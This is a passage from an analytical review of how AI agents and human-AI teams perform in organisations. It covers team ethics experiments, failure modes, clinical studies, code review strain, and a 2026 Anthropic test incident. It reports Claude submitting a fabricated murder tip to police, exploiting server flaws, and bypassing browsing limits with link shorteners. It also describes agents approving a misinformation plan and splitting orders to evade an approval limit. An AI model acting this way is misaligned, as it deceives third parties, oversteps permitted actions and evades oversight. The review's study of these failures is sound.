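The software team required coding agents to approve one another's work, which should have caught this. But reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. In one case, an agent that had written a balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation and did not mention that the two conflicted. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer may make the other agents less careful, because each assumes that ethics is someone else's job. They leave remedies, such as agents that monitor the rest of the team, to future research.

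The transcripts show that both things happened, but not how much of the gap they explain. Researchers could test the first explanation by writing the ethical constraint into every subtask and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

### Changing the structure and changing the model

Reorganising the team seems unlikely to solve the problem. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents and different mixtures of roles. Some were hierarchies, some passed everything through a central agent, some were flat and some had random connections. Structure made little difference, although hierarchies and centralised teams scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The agents' instructions mattered more. Adding a few agents told to ignore ethics made proposals less ethical without a matching gain for the business.

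The results depended heavily on the model. The table shows the difference between the team's ethics score and the single agent's, each on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the newer model almost closed the gap between the single agent and the team. In the news task, it made both more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained. Opus 4.5 teams still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores on two of the consultancy tasks, which concerned a car plant and an election, but the averages don't show this.

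The researchers also tried three other models and report similarly large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the single agent's ethics scores were already low, so the team had little room to do worse. Teams of GPT-5-Mini often failed to format their emails correctly and did less for the client than a single agent. When the researchers graded OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own specification, teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios.

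Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced all five models, so these figures do not describe current ones. But a good result for a single agent still does not always extend to the team, and only a test of the team can show whether it does. Developers publish few such tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found almost none in system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models. The exceptions were some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a single benchmark, Vending Bench Arena.

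### Six ways for a team to fail

AI-only teams can also fail at ordinary work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes six failure modes for agents that a single organisation configures and controls. It illustrates each with an invented workplace.

| Failure mode | How it arises | Example |
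|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Agents build on a colleague's error | A forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and other agents buy materials, book overtime and reserve trucks |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Agents understand a message differently | A grid agent calls a damaged substation "stable". A publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
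| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on one model share its blind spots | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt and reinforce a colleague's view | A strategy panel follows one agent's enthusiasm for social media and overlooks trade shows |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what others know or will do | One agent orders extra games consoles for an expected rush while another raises the price by 250 per cent, which kills demand |
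| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue conflicting targets | A cash-flow agent requires approval for orders over $10,000, so a stock agent splits its orders into $9,999 pieces |

Monoculture and conformity both produce agreement, but they need different remedies. Hiding the agents' opinions from one another until all have given them, as in Wang's simulated votes, would help the strategy panel but not the fraud detectors, which would need a different model or a human auditor.

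Reid and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and the results from the AI consultancy suggest an addition. A team can lose an ethical constraint because nobody included it in an agent's task. This can happen even when the agent projects a bank's revenue correctly, understands every message and does not simply go along with the other agents.

The report recommends testing in four stages, so that early mistakes do little damage:

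1. simulations in which the real agents act in an imitation of their workplace
2. tests under realistic conditions but with no connection to the outside world
3. a small pilot with extra safeguards and human supervision
4. full deployment with monitoring

If the results of one stage conflict with those of an earlier one, the organisation should find out why before going further. It should also retest any agent whose software is updated.

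Simulations are the main tool for testing agents before deployment, but a short run can miss habits that agents develop as they adapt to one another, and a simplified workplace may leave out some of the ways they could fail. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which the organisation chooses by judgement. If the agents fail in 1 per cent of simulated tasks and the factor is five, the organisation should plan for failures in 5 per cent of real tasks.

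Tests may miss rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 1,000 runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that 100 runs will all go well. Testers should therefore create problems deliberately, for instance by giving two agents contradictory goals or adding one that malfunctions. A pilot can also mislead, because its extra supervisors may fix problems without reporting them, and such problems will go uncorrected once those supervisors leave.

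### What gets lost between agents

When one agent passes work to another, it usually passes on a summary. The summary may leave out a doubt or a piece of evidence, and the next agent treats what remains as complete. If each handoff preserved 90 per cent of a client's conditions, about 73 per cent would remain after three handoffs.

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) compared seven ways of organising agents on 8,000 simulated tasks. The table shows how six kinds of team differed from a single agent.

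| Form of team | How the work moves | Quality (points) | Chance of success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Each agent passes its result to the next | −6.2 | −5.3 |
| Hierarchy | A manager divides the work and combines the results | −11.5 | −11.6 |
| Committee | Agents debate in ordinary language | −42.1 | −24.0 |
| Market | Agents take on parts of the work through structured contracts | +3.3 | +5.8 |
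| Shared memory | Agents read and write a common record | +11.7 | +19.5 |
| Adaptive | A coordinator chooses the form to suit the task | +14.0 | +23.2 |

The three forms that did worse than a single agent most resemble human offices. Liu argues that hierarchies and committees work for people partly because people share a history, know their responsibilities and can correct one another informally. Agents have only what the system passes to them. A committee of agents built on the same model may also produce several versions of one opinion. In Liu's simulation, free debate worked best with a single agent.

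Liu simulated these 8,000 tasks without a language model, using formulas he wrote for the benefits of specialisation and the drawbacks of handoffs, so the ranking partly reflects his assumptions. He also ran a small check with real models, testing four of the forms on software repair, legal review and two kinds of document work. With commercial models, the single agent, shared memory and the adaptive coordinator each succeeded in all 12 runs, and the pipeline succeeded in 10 of 12. Shared memory had the highest average quality, at 94.1, compared with 92.0 for the single agent and 89.0 for the pipeline. But the single agent was easily the most efficient once Liu accounted for coordination overhead.

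The shared-memory teams made four handoffs per task and the pipelines three, so the number of handoffs cannot explain the pipelines' lower quality. Whether later agents can still consult the original evidence may matter more. But two failed runs are too few to settle this, and with two small open models, the pipeline did better than a single agent. The commercial models were also small, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models have overtaken them.

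Shared memory is an obvious remedy to try in the AI consultancy, because a common record could keep the ethical constraint visible to every agent. Shen and colleagues varied who could email whom but did not test shared memory.

### Who goes first, the doctor or the AI?

Experiments on AI-only teams test only part of the claim about AI-enabled organisations, because these teams contain nobody who gets tired, fears blame or has a professional duty to object. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the field, treats AI-only studies as a source of hypotheses that researchers still have to test on mixed groups. It cites a 2024 analysis which found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together helped with creating content but led to worse decisions.

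Most such experiments compare work with and without AI, and fewer vary how people and AI share the work. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) varied this in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, with the AI going first for some clinicians and second for others. The AI then wrote a synthesis that pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85 per cent when the AI went first, 82 per cent when it went second, and 75 per cent when clinicians used conventional resources.

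The three-point difference between the two orders is small for a trial of this size. It does not support Siddique's proposal, made for hazard analysis, that people should finish their own work before seeing the machine's. However, the order should matter most when the AI is wrong, and an average can obscure the results in those cases. The system was a customised version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced.

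*AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, reports that neither arrangement clearly beat the AI working alone. It also describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. An experiment with radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues suggests why. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence. But if a radiologist and an AI both suspect a tumour because of the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a person or to the AI, not both.

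### Sharing a workspace

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent worked in the same workspace as its human partner, where it could chat, write text, choose or generate images, and do everything else a person could except submit the finished advertisement. The participants produced 11,024 advertisements. The researchers had people rate the advertisements and then tested them on the social network X.

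Teams with an AI made 50 per cent more advertisements per worker than all-human teams. If only people count as workers, this would be the difference between, for example, one person and an AI making 15 advertisements and two people making 20 together. The mixed teams wrote better text, and the all-human teams made better images. These differences roughly cancelled out, and advertisements from both kinds of team did about equally well on X. The AI made its images with Dall-E 3, an older image generator, so the result for images may not hold for current systems.

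Advertisements from the mixed teams were also more alike. A manager who approved good advertisements one at a time could easily miss this, because the similarity is only visible across the whole collection. If an agency's staff all worked with the same AI, its campaigns might become more alike even as their average quality rose.

People working with an AI sent 56 per cent more messages than people working with a human, and a larger share of those messages were instructions and plans. They also made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text. Mixed teams that kept to the task produced better work, while human teams that conversed in a friendly way were more productive. Ju and Aral randomised the partner but not the style of conversation, so they cannot show that changing the style would improve anyone's work. More capable people may both give clearer instructions and produce better work.

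### Changing the mixture

An organisation also has to decide how many AI agents to put in a group. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a game in which drivers repeatedly choose a route after receiving a tip and a warning. People and AI agents responded to the warning in opposite ways. One part of the study ran 24 groups of 20 players for 40 rounds, with 5, 10 or 15 AI agents in each group. Participants knew that some of the other players were AI, but not how many.

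Suppose, as an extreme case, that there are two roads, and every person takes one while every agent takes the other. A group of 10 people and 10 agents would split evenly, but a group of 20 with 5 or 15 agents would crowd one road with 15 drivers. The traffic would depend on the mixture, so nobody could predict it from the agents alone. In the experiment, the researchers filled the groups that needed more people first, so the number of agents in a group was linked to when its people arrived. They warn that this limits any conclusion about cause.

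How AI agents behave in a team can matter, as well as how many there are. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) placed one or two AI agents in discussion groups of three without telling the participants. Some agents were supportive and others were contrarian. The study concludes that agents can change how a team works even when people don't detect them.

Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, varied teams' members and methods of coordination over 1,482 data analysis sessions. Adding collaborators without coordinating them could make the results worse. A shared memory, combined with a rule that a particular person must approve certain actions, improved the results, most clearly in teams with three people. This fits Liu's finding about shared records, but the people were simulated, and real people might approve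 everything when they are tired.

Experiments with real people rarely last long enough to show a change such as automation complacency on a hospital ward, which would take weeks or months to develop. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) reviews studies of mixed teams, and most of those it lists teamed several people with one AI on a single occasion.

### Who catches the errors?

The AI reviewers in the software team let serious problems through, but agents can also catch mistakes, including people's. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments run by a team of a person, an AI leader and several specialised agents. The AI leader introduced 45 to 61 per cent of the recorded errors and caught 41 to 48 per cent, many of them its own. More than half of the corrections in each experiment involved at least two team members.

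The person and the agents noticed different things. The person saw that the measurements had shifted towards one type of structure in the material, which led two agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data. In another experiment, the person said the team had collected no data yet, but the AI leader pointed to the files on disk.

The specialised agents took on more of the analysis after the first experiment. The person caught 12 per cent of these agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third. There was no comparison team, so the rise could have come from experience, the new division of work or the material. The figures also leave out any errors that neither the person nor any agent noticed.

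## What has been observed in organisations using AI

Field studies, in which researchers follow an organisation at its normal work, can last for months or years. This is long enough for staff to lose skills or abandon a tool, but the researchers cannot hold other conditions constant. Incident reports and accident investigations show in detail how something went wrong, but not how often such failures happen. Several of the interaction effects that joint models predict appear in this evidence, but it is much harder to show that a model predicted any of them before they were observed.

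### An accurate prediction that few people used

Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands introduced a tool that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed, which in principle gives staff more time to find one. *From prediction to practice* (Raven, de Hond and colleagues, 2026) reports on the tool's first four months in a department with about 23,000 visits a year.

The hospital made an effort to involve its staff. Three focus groups shaped the tool's design, 22 people helped to plan the training, and staff got presentations, posters and hands-on help. The tool's dashboard showed each patient's chance of admission, updated every five minutes, and the predictions remained accurate throughout. Yet of the 25 doctors and nurses who answered a survey afterwards, about half said they rarely used the tool, and 17 per cent said they never did.

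Staff had to open the dashboard separately from the patient records at the start of each shift, which added work to a busy day. Nurses could see the dashboard's value for planning but had no authority to admit anyone. Doctors had the authority but often waited for test results or a specialist's agreement. Nobody had a mandate to coordinate beds across the hospital, and a shortage of ward space often delayed patients whatever the prediction. A high score therefore did not lead to any particular action.

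The tool gave no recommendations or fixed actions, partly because the clinicians had not wanted more decision rules. After using it, they complained that its predictions did not lead to any action. Fewer of them now agreed that a live dashboard could support their daily work, and the change seemed greatest among nurses. The clinicians had also become less worried that AI would replace them.

Joint models often concentrate on people who trust a machine too much. In Leiden, as with the readmission score at Duke, the problem was that people stopped using the tool or never started. The hospital could not have learned this from its waiting times. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department rose from 19.8 to 26.1 per cent, but Raven and colleagues do not blame the tool, because few people used it and the mix of patients had changed. If the share had fallen, the hospital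 might easily have credited the tool.

### Do doctors lose skill?

The best evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. AI can mark possible polyps, which are growths, on the screen. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so a common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

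*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. This is a relative fall of about 21 per cent, which Park and colleagues converted into the fastest of their yearly rates of skill loss.

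The comparison covers 1,443 examinations but was not an experiment, so the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. For instance, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer adenomas to find in the other patients. The review found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians do worse without AI after getting used to it.

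A later Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
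|---|---|---|---|
| Seven doctors with 100 to 1,000 previous examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six doctors with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All 13 doctors | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to learn from it and keep some of the benefit. Once they no longer had it, these doctors' rate stayed above its starting point, but they were also seeing a different mix of patients. After adjusting for this, the researchers found neither a lasting gain nor a loss. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

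The trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided results fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review that considers both studies, calls the evidence inconsistent. A hospital would be unwise to base its plans on either result alone.

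The same review also reports that doctors who use AI remove roughly 11 to 39 per cent more polyps that turn out to be harmless. Each removal carries a small risk for the patient and can create work for the hospital's pathologists, which may offset part of the benefit of finding more adenomas.

### Twice the changes, thinner review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. The company set no limits on how much staff could use its AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests, made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

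The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, partly because of AI. He et al. compared developers who had taken up AI with colleagues whose use had not changed, and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. They are more confident of the direction of this effect than of its size. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

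There were more developers too, so the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The table applies the figures for human review to every 100 changes developers made before the target.

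| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89 | 211 |
| Changes on which a reviewer commented | 39 | 65 |
| Changes that no person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more code than before, but there were also about nine times as many changes that no person had looked at. This fits the prediction by Carlucci and colleagues that review will drift as AI writes more code.

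The cause seems to have been reviewers' limited attention rather than blind trust in AI. He and his colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. People were just as likely to review the AI-written ones and commented on them slightly more. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the target, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

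### What a revert rate can miss

The usual warning signs did not get worse, even though lighter review should let more faults through. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out a gradual one.

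Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is easier than repairing it. If people look at less of the code, they may notice fewer of its faults. For example, if 4 per cent of merged changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of those, they revert 2 per cent of all merged changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8 per cent but developers notice and revert only a quarter of those, they still revert 2 per cent of all merged changes.

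Bug fixes per developer at the company rose about 2.6 times, while all changes per developer rose 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were clearing up old faults or repairing new ones, because they had no record of when each bug first appeared. They also had no data on service failures or on how hard the code had become to maintain, and both problems could take longer than ten months to show.

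The AI reviewers may also have caught most of what people no longer looked for, in which case review had shifted from people to AI rather than weakened. A steady revert rate is not enough to tell whether this happened, because if the AI reviewers share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, faults could go unnoticed for a long time.

The company had generous budgets and many new repositories, which made it an unusually good place to try AI. In repositories created before 2022, the gain in output was small and statistically uncertain. He and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. The strain on reviewers may also be smaller elsewhere, because a company whose output rises by a tenth has much less extra code to review.

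### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a fabricated witness report through a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model claimed to have seen someone matching a description near the street named on the page. It wrote the message during an automated test in which it invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out.

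*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) made the case public in October. It described four kinds of behaviour by Claude: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that should have required a token or payment, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic said that these cases had little real-world effect and were much less serious than break-ins it had reported earlier.

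Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to "persistence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. This explanation concerns the model, and it does not fit the false tip very well. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports. Claude behaved badly by inventing a witness, but it did not have to get around a restriction to do so.

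The design of the test mattered at least as much. The test ran on the live internet and chose its pages at random, so nobody knew in advance which organisations it would reach. Few web pages concern murder inquiries, but a large random sample is likely to include some page where a made-up message could do harm. A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it would have ruled out harmful actions that its author hadn't thought of.

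### Who could have noticed?

It took Anthropic 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police.

| Event | Date | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Claude submits the tip | 18 July | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 81 |

The police called the delay unacceptable. After Anthropic's disclosures, White House officials said that notifying the government of such incidents was not optional, according to the Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Reporting the incident immediately would have shortened the delay by only nine days. To shorten the other 72 days, Anthropic would have needed better monitoring of its own tests.

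The police had little chance of noticing. Their website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Officials have not explained why, so it is hard to know whether the filter would catch another one. If the tip had got through, a detective might have spent days looking for the witness without any reason to contact an AI company. The control structure had no feedback from the people the test could harm to the people running it.

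Gaps in responsibility can also arise between two organisations. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Leveson describes the same kind of gap in industrial accidents where several companies share the work.

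Keeping records of tests is of limited use if nobody searches them until something else goes wrong. Anthropic found three of these break-ins by searching about 141,000 records of its tests. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search then found a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. The company had gone for months without recognising what had happened in its own test.

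In response, Anthropic is changing how it trains Claude. Its other measures change how it runs tests rather than the model itself. It has shut down the test that produced the tip, added a validation step to future tests, and switched off internet access in internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Older failures

Older cases show that sound components can mislead an organisation in other ways. The care-allocation model that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need could have passed a test of how well it predicted spending. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $8,000 a year and the other costs $5,000 because they have trouble getting care. A perfect model of spending would predict both figures. If a hospital offered extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $6,000, it would help only the patient who was already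 getting more care. To find the fault, someone would have had to ask how the health system produced the data.

The Boeing 737 MAX involved no machine learning, but Boeing also relied on evidence from the wrong setting. Kroll and colleagues recount that business pressure led the company to suppress many of the safety activities around a new subsystem. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the subsystem worked differently in the 737 MAX in important ways, and nobody explained the differences to the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. A hospital that accepts an AI tool because it did well at another hospital reasons in much the same way.

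The Uber test car that killed someone in 2018 had a safety driver on board to take over if the software failed. Footage from inside the car suggested the driver could not do this effectively. Kroll and colleagues link this to a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that people who only monitor a machine become complacent and lose track of the situation. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who takes the blame when a larger system fails.

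### Would anyone have seen it coming?

Bainbridge's warning came 35 years before the crash, but it was too general to show which company would have an accident or when. The more detailed explanations come from people who already knew the outcome and are therefore prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. Anyone who knows what happened in Leiden can draw a diagram showing that the nurse who sees the prediction has no power to admit the patient. A diagram drawn before the tool arrived would have shown many other weaknesses, most of which caused no trouble.

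Warnings look clearer after an accident for the same reason. Suppose the staff of a large company raise 200 safety concerns a year, and one of them happens to describe the next accident. Investigators will correctly report that somebody had warned the managers, but the managers had 200 warnings and no obvious way to tell which one mattered.

Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations often knew about the hazards and chose not to act, and some of their examples are specific enough to withstand this objection. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that a failure was more likely if it launched in temperatures below those the rockets were designed for. The risk department at Silicon Valley Bank found in a test that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years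 later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss. This set off a run on its deposits, and the bank collapsed.

The bank's financial model contained no people or procedures, yet it showed the danger well in advance. It left out how the bank would react to an unwelcome result. A joint model could have included this, but the people asked to approve it might have been the same ones who disliked the result.

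Few cases exist in which analysts made a joint model first and somebody then checked it against later events. Companies often keep their hazard analyses private. A good analysis may also lead managers to remove the hazard, and then nobody can tell whether the accident would have happened. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant that is close to such a case, because the team using STPA did not know about the fire, but the comparison did not involve AI.

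Some published predictions can look successful because they are broad. Carlucci and colleagues modelled agents that write code, not tests on random websites. They identified late intervention as a danger for AI companies, and found that the published sources named nobody responsible for reporting safety incidents to the regulator. Both points seem relevant to the false tip, but many different incidents would fit a prediction that a company might find out too late.

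The software company shows what a more testable forecast could look like. When it announced its target in June 2025, anyone could have calculated that each reviewer would have about twice as much to review if each developer made twice as many changes and the number of reviewers grew only in line with the number of developers. That is what happened. The company's response would have been harder to predict. It could have trained more reviewers, let changes wait or limited the number of changes, but it handed much of the reviewing to AI, while people approved more changes without comment. A modeller could have written down in advance which response to expect and what share of changes people would still comment on, then checked the forecast against the company's own records within a year.
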